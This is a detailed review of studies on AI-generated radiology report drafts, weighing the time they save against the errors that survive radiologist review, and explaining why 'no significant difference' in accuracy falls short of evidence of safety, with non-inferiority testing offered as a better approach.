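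The reading times fit that explanation poorly, though. If these were the same readings, all seven batches should average about 19.8 seconds. The first batch averaged 25.8 seconds and the last 19.3, so the five in between would have to average 18.7, faster than the last. That could happen, but with steady learning the last batch should be the fastest. Until the team clarifies this, it's safer not to treat the two studies as independent evidence.

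### What unedited acceptance measures

The acceptance rate may rise because radiologists have learned which statements they can trust, because they check less, or because they have stopped rewriting accurate sentences that aren't in their own style. Only checking less is clearly bad for patients. A vendor could present the rise as a sign that radiologists have found the drafts reliable, whatever the cause.

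A change in the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays is a less likely explanation for the rise in overall acceptance from 54.6% to 60.2%. Radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so the share of normal X-rays would have had to rise from about 12% to 47% to cause that increase by itself.

The extra accepted drafts also explain little of the faster reading. Radiologists accepted only about 6 more drafts in every 100 without editing them. For that alone to cut the average by 6.5 seconds per X-ray, each avoided edit would have had to save nearly two minutes, but a whole reading took less than half a minute. So the radiologists must have become quicker at looking, checking or editing, and the published averages don't separate these.

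Researchers need to know which drafts were wrong to tell the explanations apart. In this invented example, 80 of every 100 drafts are correct and 20 contain an error.

| | Correct drafts accepted | Faulty drafts accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 50 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 55% |
| Last batch, if radiologists stop rewording | 55 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 60% |
| Last batch, if radiologists check less | 50 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 60% |

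Overall acceptance rises by the same amount in both cases, but in one of them radiologists accept twice as many faulty drafts. (The survival rate would be higher than these figures suggest, because a radiologist can edit one sentence and leave an error in another.)

If acceptance rises only for correct drafts, recording the reason for each edit would show whether radiologists had become more tolerant of wording. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024) describes an experiment with eight radiologists that recorded such reasons. If acceptance also rises for faulty drafts, eye tracking could help show whether radiologists had stopped examining the relevant area or had looked at it and believed the draft. A few readings without drafts at the start and end of the study would show whether their general standards had changed.

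Hong's team caution that greater comfort with unmodified drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and they call for studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists are willing to accept. A department that tracks the acceptance rate should interpret it at least as cautiously and shouldn't set a target for it, because the easiest way to meet a target is to stop editing drafts.

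### Flamingo-CXR and the first edited drafts

In an earlier Google study, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), Tanno, Barrett and colleagues described what they believed was the first test of clinicians revising AI-written chest X-ray reports. Their model, Flamingo-CXR, drafted reports for X-rays from a Boston hospital and a hospital group in India. Sixteen radiologists marked errors in the drafts and in the original human-written reports without knowing which was which. Two of them assessed each report.

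| X-rays | Errors per 100 AI drafts (clinically significant) | Errors per 100 original reports (clinically significant) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, abnormal | 41 (29) | 13 (10) |
| India, abnormal | 12 (9) | 15 (11) |
| India, normal | 4 (1) | 9 (8) |

The same model therefore did worse than radiologists on abnormal X-rays in one country and slightly better in the other. Tanno and colleagues note that the Boston reports are more detailed and follow templates less, which probably made them harder to imitate.

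The study is also one of the few to count misplaced findings in real drafts. Of the 41 errors per 100 drafts for abnormal Boston X-rays, 8 concerned location, 6 severity and 27 the finding itself. That last group includes references to earlier examinations, which the reviewers couldn't check. Omissions are probably undercounted because reviewers recorded errors by selecting passages they disagreed with. They could select a false "no pleural effusion", but had no passage to select if the draft never mentioned a nodule.

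The researchers then inserted the reviewers' corrections into the drafts and asked other radiologists to compare the edited drafts with the original reports. They included only X-rays whose draft had needed at least one edit. At least one of two judges considered the edited draft as good as the original or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones. Without the edits, the figures were 63% and 54%.

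The edits clearly helped, but "at least one of two" is an easy standard to meet. If both judges had chosen at random, at least one would have picked the edited draft 75% of the time, and more often if they could call a tie. Both judges preferred the original report in 34% of the American cases, even after a radiologist had corrected the draft. This is partly because the editors had only a single frontal view, while the original radiologists could use the patient's history and earlier images. Some edits also replaced a whole sentence with one word, such as "Cardiomegaly".

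The editors were also marking errors for a study rather than preparing reports to sign, as they would in normal practice, and nobody measured how long the editing took. Like trainee discrepancy rates, their corrections alone can't give a survival rate for errors. But two radiologists marked each draft, so the errors that only one of them noticed could give a rough idea of what a single editor misses.

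The percentages above come from the preprint and may not match those in the final version, which appeared in 2024 as *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*. At least some figures seem to differ. In the preprint, radiologists judged unedited drafts equivalent or preferable in 43% of American and 60% of Indian cases, while *ChestX-Transcribe*, a later paper on another model, cites 56.1% for intensive care and 77.7% for other patients.

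### Suggestions while typing

Some software offers a draft in pieces while the radiologist writes. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool with three radiologists, who each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without it. The tool first lists likely findings. As the radiologist types, it suggests the next words in grey, which the radiologist can accept with the Tab key or ignore.

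| | Suggestions accepted | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 68% | 72 s | 52 s |
| Radiologist 2 | 66% | 143 s | 127 s |
| Radiologist 3 | 41% | 134 s | 147 s |

The average time fell by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant. As in Hong's study, the radiologist who accepted least (Radiologist 3) became slower, though with three people this may be chance. That radiologist still gave the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, so a department shouldn't rely on its radiologists' impressions of how much time they save.

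Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool cut reporting time by 18% on longer reports and saved no time on shorter ones. This difference is probably exaggerated, because they sorted the reports by how long each took without AI. A report slowed by an interruption would be counted as "longer", and would probably have gone faster on another day even without AI.

Software scored how well the main findings in the finished reports matched those in the original ones, and the scores did not differ significantly (0.40 without AI and 0.37 with it). No radiologist checked either set of reports for errors or judged which suggestions were wrong. The tool also bases its suggestions partly on what the radiologist has already written, so a suggestion can follow from a mistaken first sentence even when the image gives it little support.

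### Brain MRI with a list of lesions

Only one study, among the smallest, allows even a rough calculation of how often AI errors survive review. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from a different team led by Jia-Sheng Hong in Taiwan, describes a test in which two neuroradiologists reported 30 brain MRI scans. The software marked suspected tumours on the images and listed their location and size, but didn't write prose. Both radiologists read the scans with the software first and without it three weeks later, so any memory of the scans should have favoured the unaided readings.

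The more experienced radiologist's total time fell from 42.9 to 27.9 minutes, and the other's from 101.0 to 80.5 minutes. Only the first difference was statistically significant.

Three other specialists had agreed on which lesions were real. The published percentages correspond to 44 real lesions, so the number of errors can be calculated.

| | Real lesions missed | False lesions reported |
|---|---|---|
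| Software alone | 1 | 9 |
| More experienced radiologist, without AI | 1 | 5 |
| More experienced radiologist, with AI | 1 | 1 |
| Less experienced radiologist, without AI | 0 | 9 |
| Less experienced radiologist, with AI | 0 | 4 |

The more experienced radiologist therefore kept at most one of the software's nine false lesions (11%). The less experienced one kept at most four (44%) and also found the lesion that the software missed. The true figures may be lower, since the radiologists could have added false lesions of their own. Excess survival remains unknown, because the totals don't show whether the radiologists reported the same false lesions when they worked alone.

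The results are encouraging, but they come from two people and ten false marks and omissions. Several authors work for the software's developer. The radiologists also knew they were looking for brain tumours, and each mark pointed to a specific spot they could check.

Experiments of this size are common, and some have weaker designs. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), two radiologists reported ten X-rays unaided, then saw each one again with AI text after a "short distraction". Their times with the AI text therefore measure how fast they could finish a report on an image they had already read. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports a 50% cut in time for CT scans, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, and states that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

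### What each study measured

| Study | Readers | Cases | Reference standard | Time | Accuracy | Can survival be calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eun Kyoung Hong's team, 758-image study | 5 | 758 chest X-rays | Scores from two thoracic radiologists; accuracy of findings on 258 X-rays | 34.2 to 19.8 s | Higher sensitivity for at least two findings; more false alarms for at least one reader | Not from published figures |
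| Eun Kyoung Hong's team, seven-batch study | 5 | 756 chest X-rays | Scores from two radiologists | 25.8 to 19.3 s, start to end | Scores stable for normal X-rays, variable for abnormal ones | Not from published figures |
| Tanno and colleagues | 16 | 554 chest X-rays, with edited drafts for some | Judgement of two radiologists per case | Not measured | Edited drafts at least as good for one of two judges in 80% (India) and 66% (US) | No, because the editors' corrections define the errors |
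| Pellegrini and colleagues | 3 | 50 chest X-rays | Original reports, compared by software | 114 to 105 s, not significant | No significant change in main findings | No |
| Jia-Sheng Hong and colleagues | 2 | 30 brain MRI scans | Panel of three specialists | 42.9 to 27.9 min and 101.0 to 80.5 min for all 30 | Same sensitivity, fewer false lesions | Upper limits only: 1 of 9 and 4 of 9 false lesions |

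## Results from clinical use

Radiologists in a reader study know that someone will grade their reports and that no doctor will use them to treat a patient. In clinical use, they have a queue of waiting patients and months to get used to the drafts, so the effects of workload and habit can appear. But errors are harder to find, because usually only one radiologist reads each image.

### Northwestern's 11,980 X-rays

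Between November 2023 and April 2024, Northwestern gave a limited number of radiologists access to drafts for X-rays of any part of the body. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that they had reported just before they first used one. No trainees worked on either set, and 82% of the X-rays in each were of the chest.

Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds without drafts to 159.8 seconds with them. A general speed-up at the hospital probably doesn't explain the drop, because a control group of colleagues who didn't use drafts showed no clear change over the same period. The drop also remained statistically significant whichever radiologist the researchers left out, so it didn't depend on one unusually fast person.

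The size of the time saving is less certain. Given the published margin of error, the true average could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds per X-ray. The paper reports a total saving of "over 63 documentation hours", but saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays would total about 98 hours. The paper also estimates a fall from 79 to 67 radiologist shifts, which implies about the same total if a shift lasts eight hours. A total of 63 hours would mean only 19 seconds per X-ray. The 29.4 seconds comes from a statistical model that doesn't weight every X-ray equally, which may explain the gap.

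Publicity for the study used larger numbers. The news article *AI Can Boost Radiologists' Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that some radiologists became 40% more efficient and that the drafts were 95% complete. Samir Abboud, Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology and one of the paper's authors, describes a similar gain in Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, saying he could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds before the drafts and now takes about 45. A department should base its planning on the average gain of 15.5%, since the 40% figure applies only to some radiologists.

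Even that may be too high, because radiologists had to select a template to see the draft. If they tended to skip this step for complicated cases, the X-rays with drafts would have been easier than the earlier ones, which were consecutive. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in the mix of body parts, but they didn't match the two sets on the number of abnormalities. The study also excluded anyone who had used a draft fewer than ten times, and frequent users supplied most of the data. The published median of 202 chest X-rays per radiologist means that six of the 12 chest readers reported at least 88% of the chest X-rays.

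The drafts may also help before a radiologist opens the study. In the pneumothorax test, which ran without alerting anyone, the system's flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, so the patient went home from the emergency department. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

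### How much radiologists rewrote

Huang and colleagues measured editing by word error rate, the number of words the radiologist substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. In a 50-word draft, that would be 15 or 16 word changes for a chest X-ray and 31 or 32 for a knee or wrist X-ray.

The word error rate doesn't count errors in the medical sense. A 12-word draft might read, "There is a small left pleural effusion. The lungs are otherwise clear."

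| What the radiologist does | Words changed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "left" to "right" | 1 | 0.08 |
| Shortens it to "Small left pleural effusion. Lungs otherwise clear." | 5 | 0.42 |
| Adds "Nodule at the right apex." | 5 | 0.42 |
| Signs it without reading it | 0 | 0 |

A change of style scores the same as adding a missed nodule and far higher than correcting the side of a finding, even though that correction could prevent a needle from going into the wrong side of the patient's chest.

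The higher rate for other X-rays could therefore mean that those drafts were worse, or only that radiologists describe bones in more varied ways. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that drafts saved less time on these X-rays, as they probably would have if the extra edits had been laborious. The rates are also hard to reconcile with drafts that were "95% complete", unless "complete" means covering everything the report should mention, regardless of wording.

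### What the peer review could detect

To test accuracy, radiologists at Northwestern reviewed 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts. They didn't know which were which and never reviewed their own. They scored each report from 1 (disagree with most of it) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported). A score of 2 meant the reviewer disagreed with a critical finding, one that would change the patient's immediate treatment if it were wrong. Reports written with and without drafts did not differ significantly in their scores, the ratings of their writing, or the types of error reviewers identified.

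Huang and colleagues conclude that drafts saved time with no decrease in clinical accuracy. The peer review makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller rise in serious errors. Suppose that 5% of reports written without drafts contained a critical error. With 400 reports in each group, the rate would have had to rise to about 10% for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The researchers' analysis used the whole four-point scale, so it could have detected a smaller general decline, but a rise confined to rare, serious errors would still have been hard to detect.

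The sample also gave each radiologist equal weight. This represents the staff fairly, but about half of the sampled chest reports would have come from the six people who read at most 12% of the chest X-rays. If radiologists check drafts less carefully with practice, the heaviest users, who received most of the department's drafts, are the most important to study.

Nobody compared the signed reports with their drafts to see which errors the radiologists had left in. Doing so would have unblinded the reviewers, but a second team could have made the comparison, since the hospital logged every draft. Because the reviewers could see the reports, they may also have overlooked some of the same omissions as the radiologists. They agreed unanimously on the accuracy score for only 61.4% of studies.

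### Why the addenda don't settle the question

Huang and colleagues also counted addenda that corrected errors and found 16 among the 11,980 earlier reports and 17 among the 11,980 written with drafts. They suggest this means the quality of interpretation did not change.

With so few addenda, the results are compatible with an addendum rate anywhere from about half the original to about double. The study would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if drafts had raised the number of addenda from 16 to about 36.

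Addenda also record only a small part of the errors, because someone has to notice an error and ask for a correction. In an evaluation that Aidoc released for its drafting tool First Read, reviewers found a discrepancy of likely clinical importance in 4.8% of chest X-ray reports written without AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). If Northwestern's radiologists were about as accurate, their 11,980 earlier reports would have contained about 575 such discrepancies, and the 16 addenda would account for about one in 36 of them.

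Suppose that 10% of Northwestern's drafts contained one important error each, and that excess survival was six percentage points, as in the invented example at the start. The drafts would have added about 72 errors to the signed reports. If one in 36 led to an addendum, the count would have risen from 16 to 18. So 17 addenda are about what one would expect whether or not the drafts added those errors.

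Some errors are much more likely than others to lead to an addendum. If a report puts fluid on the wrong side of the chest, the surgeon about to drain it will probably notice. A missed nodule may go unnoticed until the next X-ray, perhaps a year later, and a falsely reported harmless finding may never be discovered. The reports written with drafts were also newer, so if the researchers counted all the addenda on the same date, people had less time to notice errors in those reports.

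Huang and colleagues note that their study wasn't randomised and suggest having two radiologists read the same X-rays. Doing this for a random sample of the drafts already logged in the study would show how many errors radiologists had signed.

### A randomised study with two stages of review

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Janus-Pro-CXR, a drafting model small enough to run on a laptop, with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to report with or without the model's drafts. For each patient, one resident from each group reported on the X-ray, and a senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital issued a final version.

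| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score (out of 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Average reporting time | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The differences in quality and agreement were small but statistically significant, and scores also varied less with drafts, which may mean fewer poor reports. The published interval for the gain in quality, 0.22 to 0.28 points, is probably too narrow. Its width suggests that the analysis counted each evaluator's score as a separate patient. Each group also had only ten residents, so a few naturally careful or quick ones could have shifted the averages, and the interval does not reflect this.

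The result was less impressive in a simpler test, in which five experienced radiologists chose the better report for each patient, with no ties allowed. The majority chose the report written with a draft for 54.3% of the 296 patients. The difference from the 50% expected by chance is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The pneumonia figures are harder to interpret. Residents with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 155 patients, while residents without drafts, reading the same X-rays, diagnosed it in about 107. Bai and colleagues think the drafts probably gave residents the confidence to make a definite diagnosis instead of a tentative one, such as "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis". That could help patients whose residents would have been too cautious, but if the drafts overcalled pneumonia, the increase could also reflect automation bias. Distinguishing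 the two would require finding out which of the roughly 48 extra patients had pneumonia, for instance from CT scans or the later course of the illness.

Bai and colleagues used the signed reports as their reference standard, but these can't settle this because senior radiologists may have based them partly on the reports written with AI drafts.

The senior review also affects how far the result applies elsewhere. The scores describe the residents' reports before seniors revised them, so they measure only the first of two reviews. If residents missed 20% of draft errors and seniors missed half of those (both figures are invented), 10% would reach the final report. A department where one radiologist edits and signs the draft has no second check. The two reviews are unlikely to fail independently, because an error that is hard for a resident to see is often hard for a senior too. In this study,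 a senior who saw both residents' reports could have noticed where they disagreed, which is more help than a senior normally gets.

Bai and colleagues expect that clearer reports from residents may also let seniors make fewer changes and review faster. But they don't report how many errors the seniors corrected, and seniors would also make fewer changes if they trusted polished reports more. The researchers plan to study sending AI drafts straight to senior radiologists, which would remove a stage of review.

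The trial included only patients with no earlier chest X-ray for comparison. This made their cases easier than usual in one respect, because there was little chance of a draft wrongly describing a growing shadow as "unchanged".

### Radiology Partners and nearly 8 million drafts

The largest programme by far is at Radiology Partners. Its subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which hopes to bring the Cognita drafting models to market, says that by 22 October 2026 the models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations (about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans) and were drafting more than 37,000 a day.

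Mosaic also claims that efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays, compared with the same radiologists before they had drafts. The company doesn't define efficiency in its announcement. A 31% rise in examinations per hour would mean about 24% less time for each X-ray, so the gain is much larger if the figure refers to time saved. Northwestern's 15.5% was a reduction in time, equivalent to about 18% more examinations per hour.

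The averages cover only radiologists who had read at least 50 examinations with drafts, so they exclude anyone who tried the drafts and soon gave up. Some of the gain may also come from other software. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports that more than 2,200 of the practice's radiologists have switched to Mosaic Reporting since April 2025. If the "before" period fell before a radiologist switched, the gain attributed to the drafts includes any time the new software saved.

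The company's evidence on accuracy comes from a separate analysis of 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. The models drafted reports for the same images. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which a draft or an original report mentioned one of 50 conditions. The panels did not know which source had mentioned the condition.

| Examinations | Number | Extra confirmed findings in drafts (average) | AI drafts with errors | Original reports with errors |
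|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 40.9% | "Comparable or lower", no figure | No figure |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 43.4% | 8.8% (any error) | 17.0% (any error) |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-ray | 66,198 | 23.9% | 3.7% (clinically significant) | 6.5% (clinically significant) |

Mosaic's measure of extra findings seems to divide them by the number of findings in the original reports, since it reached 109.6% for one condition. For pneumothorax on chest X-rays it was 46.5%. If the original reports had correctly described 100 cases, the drafts would have included about 46 that those reports missed. But the measure counts only what the drafts added, so a model could miss 60 of the original 100 and still score 46.5%. The panels also had no reason to look for a pneumothorax that neither the draft nor the report mentioned, so omissions common to both went undetected.

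The error rates are more balanced because they also count the drafts' failures, and they suggest that these drafts were much better than those in some of the studies described earlier. But they compare unedited drafts with reports by radiologists who never saw a draft. Patients receive a third kind of report, which a radiologist signs after seeing a draft. That report could be better than both if the radiologist removes the draft's errors and keeps the findings it adds, or worse than the draft if the radiologist deletes correct findings, as the residents in the Aachen eye-tracking experiment probably did.

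Mosaic is unusually well placed to measure how often errors in drafts survive into signed reports. A reasonably precise estimate would need about 246 drafts with a significant error. If 3.7% of drafts have one, Mosaic would have to check about 6,600 drafts. Two independent readings of each, at three minutes a reading, would take about 660 hours. That is more than most departments could manage, but a small amount of work for a network of more than 4,000 radiologists.

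The company says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change draft findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance. It describes the early results as encouraging but gives no numbers. Like the acceptance rates in reader studies, these measures would need independent readings for comparison.

### Aidoc's evaluation of First Read

Aidoc's evaluation of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays included reports that radiologists had written with drafts from First Read. According to Imaging Technology News, independent subspecialist radiologists rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing whether the original radiologist had used First Read.

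| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |

If these results hold up, they are better news for patients than any other clinical results, because the discrepancies were in radiologists' reports, not in raw drafts. Differences this large in a sample of this size are unlikely to be due to chance if the groups were roughly similar in size.

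The comparison may also be unfair, because radiologists would have had fewer discrepancies even without the drafts if they used First Read mainly for simpler scans or were better than their colleagues to begin with. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and there seems to be no published paper explaining why some cases were read with the software and others without it. Aidoc released the results, but it is unclear who paid for the study and the reviewers. In the announcement, "peer-review study" means that radiologists reviewed one another's reports, not that a journal's referees examined the research.

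About four in five of the reviewers' disagreements with CT reports concerned something likely to be clinically important, compared with about two in five in the Nottingham audit of trainee reports. The reviewers may have passed over small errors, or the adapted scale may count less serious errors as important, so the rates shouldn't be compared directly with those from other hospitals.

Aidoc (2026) lists automation bias among the known risks of drafting software. A fall in total discrepancies doesn't rule it out, since the drafts could have caused some errors while preventing more. Better review might still remove the errors the drafts caused.

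## Weighing time saved against errors

Whether AI drafts are worth using depends on how much time they save radiologists and how many errors they add or remove. Published studies often report a percentage of time saved and "no significant difference" in accuracy. The percentage means little without knowing what the researchers timed, and finding no significant difference does not show that accuracy was the same.

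### What researchers time

| Measure | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image reading | Time spent looking at the image | Writing, checking and correcting text |
| Documentation | Time spent writing or editing the report | Looking at the image before writing begins |
| Case opening to signature | Everything between those two events, including interruptions | Work between cases, and later corrections |
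| Output per shift | Reports signed in a working day | Whether the cases were easier or the radiologist worked faster without help from drafts |

Measures with similar names can also cover different steps. Pellegrini and colleagues timed writing from the first keystroke to the last. That probably leaves out the time radiologists spend adjusting the tool's list of likely findings before they type, and any final check of the text. Acosta and colleagues timed from opening the case to signing, which would include both.

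The eye-tracking experiment in Aachen shows how much the choice matters. These are the more experienced readers' results, first for typing free text and then for correcting a template that an AI model had filled in.

| Measure per X-ray | Free text | Prefilled template | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reporting time | 62 s | 19 s | 69% |
| Gaze resting on the report | 9.2 s | 4.2 s | 54% |
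| Gaze resting on the image | 8.1 s | 6.5 s | 20% (not significant) |

All three percentages come from the same readings. A vendor could truthfully advertise 69%, even though the readers spent nearly as long looking at the image as before. The saving also depends on what the AI is compared with. Khoobi and colleagues had the same people fill in an empty template, which took 24 seconds, so the AI's entries reduced reporting time by only 21%.

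Percentages from different studies are even harder to compare because the starting times differ. Northwestern's drafts saved 29.4 seconds per X-ray, or 15.5%. In Eun Kyoung Hong's study of 758 chest X-rays, reading without a draft took 34.2 seconds. Drafts cut that by 42%, or 14.4 seconds, about half the time saved per X-ray at Northwestern.

In a follow-up at Northwestern, AI drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per CT report and raised efficiency by nearly a quarter (Carey, 2025, *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*). The percentage gain in efficiency is about one and a half times that for X-rays, but the saving in minutes is almost 12 times as large.

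Managers most want to know output per shift, but researchers usually project it from the time saved per report. Bai and colleagues, for example, multiply their saving of 27 seconds by 200 chest X-rays a day to get 90 minutes. This assumes the radiologist reads nothing but chest X-rays and saves as much time on the last as on the first. The 27 seconds also come from residents, whose reports a senior radiologist still had to review. To measure output directly, a department would have to count signed reports per hour worked, with and without drafts, for a similar mix of cases.

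### Means, medians and a few very long cases

Most reports take a moderate amount of time, but a few take much longer, perhaps because the case is complicated or a phone call interrupts the radiologist. Statisticians call such data skewed. The long cases raise the mean (the total time divided by the number of reports) but hardly affect the median (the time of the middle report when all are ordered from shortest to longest).

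The Harvard pilot by Acosta and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Its abstract gives a fall in "average reporting time" from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%, but the results section shows that these are medians. The paper also gives each reader's mean. Averaging the three readers' means gives about 675 seconds with the normal template and 578 with the draft, a saving of only 14%. (The figure is approximate because the researchers excluded one report.)

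The reader whose mean time rose with drafts had a slightly lower median time with them (879 seconds, against 904 without), so a typical scan took a little less time even though the whole set took longer.

The mean is the right figure for staffing, because total hours equal the mean time per report multiplied by the number of reports. Over 1,000 scans, the means give a saving of about 27 hours, while using the medians instead would give 38. The median is better for describing a typical case, and a case left open over lunch doesn't distort it.

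Acosta and colleagues ran the pilot's statistical test (p = 0.003) on the logarithms of the reading times, which reduces the influence of very long cases. The test therefore concerns the percentage change in the time for a typical reading more than the change in total time, and it doesn't show how many hours the drafts saved.

Different correct summaries of the same data can make the time saved look larger or smaller. In the brain tumour study by Jia-Sheng Hong and colleagues, the more experienced reader's total time for the 30 scans fell by 35%. The median percentage saved per scan, which indicates what a department can expect on a typical scan, was 40%.

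Some summaries highlight the largest time saving, such as the 40% cited in publicity for Northwestern's drafts. Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues (2025) likewise report in the abstract of *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* that AI cut reporting time "by up to 56%". They reviewed 23 studies that were too different to combine, so 56% is the best result, not an average.

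### Which readers and cases save time

In the Harvard pilot, one reader's mean time fell by 44%, another's by 11%, and the third's rose by 7%. Some radiologists may therefore be unable to safely meet a quota based on the average. A radiologist may also save the most time by checking the least, so each radiologist's time is worth comparing with their errors.

Less experienced readers often save more time. In Aachen, filling in the template saved novices a further 20 seconds per X-ray, compared with 5 seconds for more experienced readers. A hospital that measures the time its trainees save will probably overestimate how much its senior radiologists would save.

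The evidence is mixed on whether drafts save more time on abnormal cases than on normal ones. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, the saving was largest for abnormal X-rays, where time fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 minutes, but the radiologists had already read each image unaided. Bai and colleagues found that drafts saved 32.5 seconds on X-rays with three or more findings and 27.0 seconds on X-rays overall. The percentage saving was smaller on the complex cases (16.4% against 18.3%) because they took longer without a draft.

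Pellegrini and colleagues found the largest time saving, about 23%, on X-rays with a single finding. The saving may be smaller on other X-rays because a normal report takes little writing and a report with several findings needs more checking and correction. Their comparison by number of findings is more trustworthy than their comparison of long and short reports, because the number of findings doesn't depend on how long the radiologist took.

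If savings differ in this way, the average saving will depend on a hospital's mix of patients. Suppose that drafts save 10 seconds on a normal X-ray and 45 on an abnormal one. An outpatient clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal would save an average of 17 seconds per X-ray. An intensive care unit where 20% are normal would save 38, even with the same software and equally fast radiologists.

### Editing burden in the 2026 systematic review

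A draft saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the report. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies and assessed the evidence on this work, including reporting time, the number of corrections and edit distance. Only 11 studies contributed evidence, and no two were similar enough to combine. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and strongly suspected that unfavourable results had gone unreported.

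In a study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, with more benefit for junior radiologists. In a study of impressions, however, a model's drafts took longer to edit than the radiologist baseline (18.3 seconds against 12.2) and needed more words changed (12.3 against 5.7).

Despite the second result, drafting may still have saved time. The baseline was probably editing impressions that radiologists had already written, so the 12.2 seconds would exclude the time spent writing them. In that case, the model would save time overall if writing an impression takes more than about six seconds.

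In both studies, the AI wrote an impression from findings already in words, not from images, so checking it mostly meant comparing one text with another rather than searching an image.

Failed drafts can also distort the results, and studies rarely account for them. If researchers exclude a garbled draft from their timings, they also exclude the time a radiologist spent reading it, deleting it and starting again.

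### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equal safety

An ordinary significance test shows whether the data are surprising enough to reject the assumption that two methods have the same error rate. If they aren't, the rates may be equal, or the study may have been too small to reveal a difference. The Harvard pilot, with only 19 errors in total, was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

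Yet researchers often treat a non-significant result as reassuring. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern, Acosta and colleagues, and Pellegrini and colleagues all describe accuracy or quality as preserved after a non-significant test, but none of them tested whether any loss stayed below a limit set in advance. Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

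A large sample doesn't help if the researchers' measure can't detect the errors that matter. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls this a lack of assay sensitivity. If reviewers overlook the same nodules as the radiologists, they could review 100,000 reports and find no difference, even if AI drafts had caused hundreds of misses.

### Testing whether drafts are no worse

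A **non-inferiority test** asks whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than an agreed amount, called the margin. No study can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, because that would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out. For drafts, the researchers would try to show that

*e*(with drafts) − *e*(without drafts) < *M*

where *e* is the share of signed reports with a serious error and *M* is the margin. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference, usually at 90%, and conclude that drafts are non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below *M*.

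In this invented example, 5% of reports written without drafts contain a serious error, and the margin is one percentage point.

| | 1,000 reports in each group | 10,000 reports in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors without drafts | 50 (5.0%) | 500 (5.0%) |
| Serious errors with drafts | 52 (5.2%) | 520 (5.2%) |
| 90% confidence interval for the difference | −1.4 to 1.8 points | −0.3 to 0.7 points |
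| Ordinary test | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Non-inferiority within 1 point | Not shown | Shown |

The ordinary test gives the same result in both columns, but only the larger study rules out a rise of one percentage point. Northwestern's peer review had 400 reports per group. Even if reviewers had found serious errors in exactly 5% of each group, the interval would have extended to a rise of 2.5 points, so the result would have been compatible with 50% more serious errors.

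If the true rates are equal, the number of reports needed in each group for an 80% chance of success is approximately

*n* = 2*e*(1 − *e*) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / *M*²

With *e* = 5% and *M* = 1 point, this is about 5,900. Doubling the margin to 2 points reduces it to about 1,500. The formula assumes independent reports, so a real study would need more. Having radiologists read the same images with and without drafts could reduce the number.

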